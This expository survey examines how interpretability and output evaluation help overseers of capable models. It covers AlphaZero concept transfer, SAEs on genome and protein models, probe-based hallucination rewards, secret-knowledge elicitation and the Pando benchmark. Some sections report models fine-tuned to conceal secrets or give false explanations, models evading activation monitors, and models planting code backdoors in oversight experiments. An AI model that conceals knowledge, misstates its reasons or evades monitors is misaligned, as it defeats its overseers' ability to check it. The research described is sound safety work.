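Schut, Tomašev and colleagues made a more determined attempt in chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. The final version appeared as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Like Leela, an open-source reimplementation, it combines a neural network with a search.

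The researchers represented a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer. They had no labels for unknown concepts, so they relied on AlphaZero's own preferences. Its search compares many possible continuations of a game and chooses one. If a plan lies behind the chosen line of play, the concept that motivates the plan should be stronger along that line than along a rejected one. To find v, they solved this problem:

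minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ holds the activations after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ holds those after t moves of the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. Minimising the sum of absolute values sets most entries of v to zero. If a single activation is higher throughout the chosen line than the rejected one, v may need only one nonzero entry. As written, an all-zero v would also satisfy the condition, so a practical version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum difference between the two sides.

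The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that aim to prevent something. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero may have picked between them arbitrarily. They also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off from it a move or two later. Each extra comparison rules out more candidates for v and makes it less likely that v mixes several concepts.

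The researchers looked for advanced concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other.

The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and put each layer's activations in a matrix with one row per position. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary.

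| Layer | Rank for human games | Rank for AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 412 more directions than those from human games, about 5% more. The input ranks were almost equal, so the difference doesn't seem to come from more varied boards. Schut and colleagues took the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts that human games lack, and searched for them in layers 19 and 23. The evidence is only suggestive, because a direction counts towards the rank even if the activations barely vary along it, and some of the extra directions may represent arrangements of pieces that grandmasters would understand but rarely reach.

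### Which concepts survived the filters

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied only to a single position. The first filter therefore kept concepts that another network, the student, could learn. For each concept, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept's vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero saved during training that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

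Student networks trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes had about the same effect on those positions as 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training. This stage of filtering removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basic directions from the activations in human games and another from those in AlphaZero's games. They then approximated each concept with k directions from each set and calculated

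novelty = ‖v − v_human‖² − ‖v − v_AlphaZero‖²

where v_human and v_AlphaZero are the closest approximations to v that each set allows. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. At these rates, 1,000 candidates would leave about 24 after the first filter and 17 or 18 after the second.

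### The test with four grandmasters

The students in the final test were four grandmasters with current or former world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

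| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, or an average of 0.85 per concept. The study reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small, since these results imply an ordinary standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement is still larger than chance would usually produce, but by a much narrower margin.

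In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This left Black's pawn on h6, where it weakened the king's defences. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better, a sacrifice that would lose with the pawn on its original square. AlphaZero was using a familiar idea, provoking a weakness, in an unfamiliar way, to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice. In another puzzle from the same concept, it prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural". This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying and two of four afterwards.

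### How much the grandmasters learned

Puzzles with counterintuitive solutions may simply have taught the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway. The test with people had no comparison group that studied other difficult AlphaZero positions. Such a group could have settled the question, as it did for the student networks.

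Such a group would also have shown how much the network's internals contributed. The grandmasters studied only positions and moves, as players had already done with AlphaZero's published games, and the concept vectors only determined which puzzles they saw. This selection clearly helped the student networks, but puzzles chosen without looking inside the network might have worked as well for people.

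The filters make it hard to say what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The first kept only concepts that an earlier version of the program could learn quickly, so it may have removed those that are hardest for people too. The students were also among the world's best chess players, chosen because Schut and colleagues suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn the concepts. But the grandmasters had limited time and couldn't ask AlphaZero why it rejected their moves, so longer or more interactive teaching might achieve more.

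Learning a concept from examples is also different from being able to state it, and the method produces no written description. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept in the bishop and pawn puzzles as White using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims and improve the placement of the pieces. They concede that this may not capture the concept and that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. Linking the vector to known concepts, such as control of space, only partly explained the concept. A grandmaster who has learned the pattern may play better chess, but an overseer who has to explain a decision to others, or work out where the pattern stops applying, needs a description.

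*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) uses the AlphaZero study as its example of people learning from superhuman models. It lists the study among interpretability work with concrete, well-validated uses, though a test with four people is weak validation. The paper also calls translating internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether an AI diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, not which pixels the model responded to. The AlphaZero study didn't need this translation because it used chess puzzles to teach the concepts.

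*Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the study with a claim by Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, that unsupervised methods should scale to superhuman systems. The study supports this claim in part, because it found useful directions without human labels. But it relied on a search that ranks thousands of alternatives, and on a game in which a strong engine's evaluations are close to ground truth. In domains where results can't reveal the model's mistakes, people who learn to choose as it does might learn those mistakes too.

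### Known and new features in a model of DNA

Biologists would gain more than chess players would from looking inside a model, because they can't understand a genome model's outputs by reading them. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 learned to predict DNA from 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Goodfire's *Phylogeny manifold* points out that nobody can see what a DNA sequence means at a glance, as they could with text or a picture. Yet Evo 2 can predict how mutations will affect an organism, including mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without any training on that task.

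Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an SAE on layer 26 of the model. Brixi and colleagues (2026), in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report that the model represents the following:

- the boundaries between exons and introns, the parts of a gene that cells keep and those they cut out when they copy it
- the sites where certain proteins attach to DNA to control a gene
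- elements of protein structure
- prophages, which are viral DNA inside bacterial genomes

Biologists already knew about all of these concepts, so finding them in Evo 2 added none to biology, though it showed how much the model had learned from raw sequences. *Goodfire's Interpreting Evo 2* presents extracting previously hidden biological knowledge as a hope for the future.

The researchers labeled the features in a way that made new concepts unlikely to appear. *Contrastive feature search* explains that they started from a concept and looked for a matching feature, whereas the usual procedure is to start from a feature and work out what it means. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* likewise displays features that match known concepts in 100 bacterial genomes, ranked by how accurately they match. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found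 SAE features more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 tests, but those tests also measure agreement with existing human annotations.

A feature for a familiar concept can still lead to discoveries. Researchers can use the prophage feature to search for prophages, and any they find outside the existing catalogues would be new examples of a known kind. Goodfire has since used Evo 2's internals more practically in *EVEE explaining genetic variants*. It trains small classifiers on the model's activations to make predictions about mutations, then explains each prediction by the biological features the mutation disrupts. This is close to reading a single fact with a probe, and it doesn't require anyone to learn a new concept.

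Features from a protein model are better candidates for new concepts. *InterPLM* (2024) applied SAEs to ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, and found up to 2,548 features per layer that correlated strongly with up to 143 known biological concepts. Other features responded to coherent patterns that match no existing annotation. These might be discoveries, or they might be patterns that specialists already know but that are missing from the database. The study used language models to propose descriptions of such features, but a plausible description can still be wrong.

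Biologists can check a feature against decades of experiments and curated databases, as *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models* points out. If a feature seems to mark an unknown type of binding site, a laboratory can test whether anything binds there. In this respect, biology is closer to chess than to a ten-year business plan, although an experiment takes far longer than playing out a position.

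### Whether larger models are easier to read

AlphaZero belongs on the last part of Olah's curve, where readability falls as models surpass human level. The grandmasters found its ideas strange but could learn some of them, much as Olah had hoped for AlphaGo Zero. One program can't establish a trend, and Olah has since said that he drew the curve for a talk around 2017 to convey a vague intuition and that people shouldn't take it too seriously.

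In the largest direct test so far, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 120,000 responses to measure how well people could interpret 767 individual units in nine image models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the latest generation seemed harder. Neither larger models nor larger training sets helped. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network Olah found clearer than AlexNet, so the improvement he noticed did not continue in later models.

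This result could fit Olah's curve, because image classifiers have already reached roughly human accuracy on the standard benchmark, and he would expect readability to peak there. But the same models make mistakes on unusual photographs that few people would make, so it is hard to say when a classifier has reached human level. A test of the curve needs to set that point in advance, because otherwise the curve can explain either a rise or a fall in readability.

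Interpreting single units may also underestimate how clear a model's concepts are. In ESM-2, *InterPLM* found at most 46 neurons per layer that clearly matched a known concept. These neurons covered only 15 concepts, while SAE features matched 143. A larger network might therefore have clearer concepts but spread them over more units. Filan raised the opposite concern about the early image classifiers that had seemed clear. When researchers generate an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and allow a wide enough range of images, the result often doesn't look like anything recognizable. He took this as a sign that people don't really understand what such neurons represent.

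The evidence for language models is patchier. Single-layer transformers are fairly easy to interpret and larger ones are harder, which fits the first fall in the curve. Olah thinks the main cause in language models, unlike in image models, is superposition. If he is right, better tools for separating features could recover some of the lost interpretability even if the concepts stayed the same. In the SHIFT experiments, people identified irrelevant features about as successfully in Gemma-2-2B as in the much smaller Pythia-70M, but the concepts involved, gender and profession, are familiar to people whatever the model's size. These results don't show how understandable the concepts would be in a language model more capable than its overseers.

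### Whether strong learners share concepts

How quickly models become harder to read as they surpass human ability depends partly on whether they learn the same concepts as people. The natural abstractions hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed, predicts that they mostly will, because some patterns are useful to almost any system that has to predict the world. Trees are one such pattern, and an alien visitor would probably notice them too.

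AlphaZero supports this view. It was trained without human games or any reward for human-like play, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network. Many became readable during the same period of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. An unsupervised method, which did not start from a list of human concepts, also found several factors that people could interpret.

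Other chess results point the other way. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift toward alien representations, but low accuracy for a human concept doesn't establish that another concept has replaced it. A simpler explanation is that the deeper layers have to produce a move, and the network may discard information about the centre after using it.

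*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that the answer depends on the type of concept. For everyday objects such as dogs and chairs, the features people use may be about as good as any, so a stronger model would gain little from replacing them. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien, just as concepts in physics have changed greatly since the ancient Greeks while the concept of a dog has stayed much the same. The essay also predicts that models will invent specialised concepts for their own tasks, as people invented the concept of a pawn for chess. The effort that new concepts require may slow this down, since nobody needs quantum mechanics to predict the path of a cannonball, but that effort matters less for more capable models.

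It is harder to tell whether a model would learn our concepts about people. Betrayal, for example, depends on how human minds work, so a learner that never deals with people might not need the concept. A language model has to predict what people write and do, and the concept would help with that, though the model's version might have different boundaries.

Most searches are biased toward convergence because they probe only for human concepts. If a network also had equally useful concepts that people can't form, these probes would never reveal them. Schut and colleagues used a novelty filter to look for concepts that such probes miss, but they also kept only teachable ones.

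Even a small share of unfamiliar concepts could prevent an overseer from following a chain of reasoning. Suppose people share 90% of a model's concepts and a decision depends on ten of them, drawn at random. The chance that people know all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An overseer who only asks whether the camera shows what is in the vault needs the model to have just that one concept in a form that people recognise. Even the essay on alien concepts predicts that the model will have it in such a form when the subject is cameras and diamonds.

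## Internals and outputs compared on the same job

An overseer with a single task can try both reading a model's internals and evaluating its outputs, without considering how alien the model's concepts are. Since 2025, several research teams have compared methods that read activations with methods that use only the model's text, testing both on the same task and scoring them against known answers. None of the models was superhuman at its task, but the comparisons show how much internals add over a fair attempt to use outputs alone.

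### Probes as a reward for accuracy

One of the best results for internals comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model.

Gemma answered about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, several times each. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims, around 65 per answer, and looked them up on the web. It checked every claim twice, and a verdict counted only if both checks agreed. Of about 5 million claims, 23% were unsupported. Prasad and colleagues then trained two probes on Gemma's activations to do the same job. One finds where each claim starts and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim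 is false.

When that probability reaches 0.7, the system prompts Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, estimate whether a withdrawal or a correction succeeds. Their estimates are the main reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. The original Gemma also writes a judgment of whether each response is readable and specific.

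The combined system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table breaks this down, with counts averaged over three training runs.

| Stage | False claims left per answer | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| After training | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting the claims those corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

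The largest gain came from having earlier corrections in the context. Once an answer contained a few, Gemma wrote more carefully and made slightly fewer claims. Much of this gain did not depend on the reward, because the untrained Gemma already made about 26% fewer false claims when the same probes flagged its claims and its own corrections were inserted.

Gemma also learned to stop maintaining true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, of which there were about 0.9 per answer. The original model had maintained roughly 30% to 45% of such claims, but the trained model maintained none. Maintaining a claim earned no reward. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the text. In one, the model wrote that it did not know of a real court case the user had asked about, then kept retracting whatever it wrote about the case.

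### What the probes added

Prasad and colleagues also compared probes of Gemma's internals with Gemma's own stated ratings. For each flagged claim, the untrained model wrote 256 withdrawals or corrections. Either the probes picked the best one, or Gemma rated each from 1 to 10 and the highest-rated one was used. A single attempt resolved 17% of the false claims that the probes had caught. Selecting by Gemma's ratings raised this to 22%, and selecting by the probes raised it to 34%. The paper describes the gap between the two methods as nearly 15 points, although its detailed results show about 13.

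Gemma's activations apparently contained a better ranking than Gemma could express in its ratings. But the comparison was unfair, because the probes had learned from about 628,000 graded examples and Gemma had only a written instruction. Fine-tuning Gemma to give ratings that match those grades would be fairer. The team did fine-tune Gemma to write corrections and withdrawals, using the data behind the reward probes. With the detection probes still in place, this reduced hallucinations by 39.4%, well short of 58%, but the 39.4% comes from a single run. In an earlier version of the project, training against Gemma's own ratings made the model hallucinate more.

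The advantage in cost is larger. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818, for running 128 graphics processors for 12.43 hours. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost $344,064, at $35 per thousand web searches and one search for each of 9.8 million responses. Neither figure includes the labels used to train the probes. At the same price, with one search per request, labeling the claims and grading the corrections would cost roughly $60,000. Adding that estimate to the cost of the probes reduces the saving in a first project from about ninetyfold to about fivefold, though later projects with the same model could reuse the labels.

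So the evaluation of outputs came first, and the probes made it practical to repeat millions of times. The probes could not have replaced that evaluation, because it was their only source of labels for false claims. If no judge can tell which claims are false, an overseer has to hope that a probe trained on easier claims also works on harder ones, and earlier experiments found this unreliable.

Gemini also scored the final results, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the labels. If Gemini regularly marks some kind of false claim as true, the probes learn the same error, and the final score doesn't reflect it. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which offers some protection against this for claims that people can look up.

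Models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations, so training against a probe is risky. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it read what the model in training had written. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. They conclude that in this case it was easier for the model to learn to correct errors than to evade the probe, but they warn that further training might change that. Using a frozen copy also makes feature extraction harder to separate from output evaluation, because the copy is evaluating another model's text even though a probe reads the verdict from the copy's activations.

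### Probes in front of a stronger judge

The main attraction of probes as monitors for models in use is also that they need little compute. Prasad and colleagues suggest running a more compute-intensive judge only when the probe is unsure. They compare this with recent monitoring systems that combine probes with capable language models, including the one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Such systems use the monitored model's internals to select which outputs to evaluate.

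A judge who sees only the claims a probe flags can't catch the errors the probe misses. In the hallucination experiment, the detection probe caught 56% of false claims, and 85% of its alarms were correct. For every 100 false claims, it would flag 56, along with about 10 true ones. The judge could dismiss those 10 false alarms but would never see the other 44 errors. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more of them, but the judge would have more claims to check.

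### SAE features against simpler probes

Goodfire trained these probes directly on activations. Training them on SAE features instead might work better, because a probe that only has to choose among a few features should need less data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, mostly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. Both kinds of probe read internals, so the study can't show whether internals beat outputs, but it does indicate which kind of probe should be compared with outputs.

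For each of 113 tasks, the team picked whichever of five ordinary kinds of probe did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added, which should have improved results on fresh test data if SAEs were useful. An SAE probe was selected in 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no average benefit when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare or when the team flipped some of the labels at random.

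On unfamiliar data, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes. One SAE feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On a French translation of the text, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English words more than to the idea. An overseer who had inspected only English examples could easily have named it too broadly.

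SAEs did better when the labels were systematically wrong. In a well-known set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from a quarter of the labels. On the mislabeled sentences, the feature was right considerably more often than an ordinary probe, which had learned from the bad labels. Systematic errors like these made training favor the human simulator in the invented example of 1,200 statements. The feature's advantage was limited, since it and the probe were about equally accurate over all the sentences, and the probe also pointed to many of the labeling errors.

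Comparing SAEs with weak baselines can make them look better than they are. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use a whole text but restricted ordinary probes to its last token (a word or part of a word), the SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, that fell to 8.7%. The researchers cite SHIFT as one of the few successes for SAEs on a practical task, but note that each of these successes concerns a single example. Nanda was the senior author of this study, and his team at Google DeepMind was similarly disappointed by SAE probes, so the two findings are not independent.

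Simple methods are also hard to beat when the aim is to change a model's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

### Secrets that a model gives away

Internals should have a clearer advantage when a model has information that it doesn't reveal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three kinds of model to use secret information while denying that they had it. The first gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The second follows encoded instructions. The third tailors its advice to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

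A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. Cywiński and colleagues told it what kind of secret to look for, then gave it the results of one technique at a time. The format follows Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it.

The techniques that read internals included SAEs and the logit lens, which applies a language model's final step to an earlier layer to see which words it favours there. This is close to what Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela. For the SAEs, the team ranked each feature by

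score = average activation × log(1/d)

where d is how often the feature is active in general, so that features active on almost any text rank low. The secrets did leave traces. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports that when a model was giving hints about the word "smile", the logit lens showed a clear peak for that word around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

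Even so, the best technique in all three settings needed no access to internals. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. SAEs and the logit lens also helped the auditor consistently, but not as much. Another successful approach, taken from the Anthropic game, was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. The idea is that training in secrecy mainly affects the replies a model gives as an assistant, so it may reveal the secret when it writes as somebody else.

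This result strongly favors using outputs to uncover shallowly hidden secrets. Fine-tuning on a few similar examples can leave artificial traces in the activations that make the internals easier to read, so Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation for two of the models. But each secret was something the model could state in a few words, and the models had learned to conceal it only through brief extra training. A model that had learned to hide something throughout its training might not complete the sentence so readily.

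In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that their developers had trained to censor themselves, instead of planting secrets in models. Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, often makes false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. It sometimes answers the same questions correctly, which suggests that it has the knowledge. The team wrote 90 test questions on 12 censored topics and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model and checked with another.

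Again, the methods that most reliably produced true answers did not alter the activations during use. They were giving the model examples of truthful answers, fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects, and removing the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant. In one version of the last method, the prompt was a transcript in which a censored AI dodges the question, followed by the label "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue. The researchers also tried shifting the activations towards honesty and removing the direction associated with refusal, but neither was among the most reliable methods, and no method eliminated false answers.

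The two approaches performed almost equally well at detecting falsehoods, as opposed to preventing them. Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, and it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and cost less to run. The team looked for questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes didn't, which favoured success at detection.

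### When the model explains itself falsely

If a model explains its decisions honestly, an overseer may have nothing to gain from its activations. Unless an experiment controls for this, an interpretability tool can get credit for information that the overseer could have obtained by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built a benchmark with this control. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes/no decisions about cases with ten listed properties. Each copy's hidden rule was a decision tree, a series of questions about one to four of the properties. For example, a copy deciding whether to buy a car might consider only the year and the colour.

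A third of the copies learned to give their true reasons. Another third learned to give confident reasons based on properties that the rule doesn't use, and the rest learned no explanations. An auditor made up of two language models received a copy's decisions on ten random cases and had to predict its decisions on 90 others. In most conditions the auditor also received either the copy's stated reasons or the output of an interpretability tool.

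Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much such a tool can help. Let D be the ten decisions, V the copy's explanation and W the tool's output, and let A be the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

where I measures how much W reveals about the decision on a new case to someone who already has that case, D and V. If I is zero, the tool can't help at all. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most 5 percentage points. An actual auditor can still do worse with extra information, since it may misread what the tool shows.

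The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods, with a margin of about two points either way.

| What the auditor used | No explanations | Honest explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
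| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Vote among decision trees that fit the ten decisions | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching, a refinement of gradient methods, estimates how much each property contributed to a decision. It was the best method when the model's explanations were missing or false, and it improved on using the decisions alone by about four points. When the explanations were honest, asking the model worked better. SAE features and circuit tracing, which is meant to map the steps of a computation, gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

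The method in the last row of the table uses neither internals nor a language model. It takes a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten known decisions. With false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. It has an advantage because it relies on the fact that the rule is a decision tree, which a real overseer wouldn't know. Still, a more thorough analysis of the outputs could have supplied some of the information that relevance patching added.

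The model's activations helped more with identifying which properties mattered than with predicting decisions. On a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named properties, relevance patching without explanations scored 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the vote among trees and 61.6% for the auditor using the decisions alone. Much of this advantage disappeared in the predictions, because the auditor also needed the exact thresholds in the rule, such as how high a risk score had to be.

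To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues also measured, for a sample of the copies, how much each tool's scores depended on which property it was examining and how much on whether the rule used that property. Whether the rule used the property accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, which depended mostly on the property itself. Relevance patching picked up the information the model used to decide, while the logit lens mainly picked up information from the model's input. The researchers then had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on relevance patching, but its 78 attempts gained only one or two points.

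Zhong and colleagues regard these results as a warning, since real models are larger and nobody knows in advance what their rules look like. But the benchmark may favour internals because the auditor could not choose its cases. It was given ten at random, and relevance patching's lead grew to about ten points when the auditor had only three. An overseer who could choose the cases would change one property at a time and watch whether the decision changed, as with the g2 pawn. Zhong and colleagues leave that test for later work.

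## How far AI assistance extends the evaluation of outputs

The overseers in these comparisons only read the model's text, asked it questions or studied a fixed set of its decisions. Scalable oversight tries to get more from outputs by giving the overseer AI systems that point out flaws, argue against an answer or split it into parts a person can judge. The better this works, the less an overseer needs from the model's internals.

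### When checking is easier than producing

These methods assume that people can check work they couldn't have produced. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind stated this assumption in their 2018 research agenda for many tasks, but not all. For example, a Sudoku puzzle that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check. In complexity theory, such problems belong to the class NP, which roughly contains those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Searching for a small circuit in a network is also in this class.

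The assumption is safest for a proof in a formal language such as Lean, because a computer can check every step. An overseer can then accept the proof without following it or trusting its author. OpenAI claims to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model took about 88 hours to develop the claimed solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

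Programs are also easy to check if the tests cover every possible input, but tests rarely do. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models hide backdoors in solutions to programming problems. A backdoored program counted only if it passed the original tests but gave a wrong answer on an input the attacker had chosen.

For most other work, people check outputs against a list of criteria that may be incomplete. In 2006, a bank could have checked an investment plan for expected returns and credit ratings, then approved a large purchase of mortgage-backed securities. To see what the list left out, the bank would have needed to understand the housing market better than most professionals did. Noticing that a criterion is missing can take more understanding than producing a plan that meets the listed criteria.

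Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that grandmasters' marks would have been a good way to rank chess programs in 1970, but became meaningless once the programs played better than the grandmasters. Chess programs can be ranked by playing one another, but medicine has no equivalent contest. If a model found a cancer that no doctor could see on the scan, it would be marked wrong on a test graded by doctors. The patient's diagnosis a year later would prove the model right, but only if someone went back to check. Treatment recommendations are even harder to evaluate, because doctors would reject one that seemed wrong to them, so the result that could prove it right would never occur.

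### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro. Some results have machine-checked Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

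About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, a computer has checked about 156 of them, and the other 216 depend on human readers.

Those readers soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three the day after the release, and Mint reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the share with errors could be much higher, since so many papers take a long time to read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain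 possibly serious errors.

Some of the papers are very hard to check because experts can't follow them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the papers as AI rubbish, although Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that those he looked at cited other people's work better. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. When the article's author asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, the model's answer was that the result was "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the proof can't tell whether the proof or the model's assessment of it is wrong.

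Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Readers need them to judge how far to trust the unchecked proofs. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for 2% of the other 3,700. Then 74 of the 374 proofs that look right, or about a fifth, are false.

A Lean proof removes most of this risk, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the paper's claim. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who reads the paper to learn why the result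 holds is therefore reading an argument that no computer has checked.

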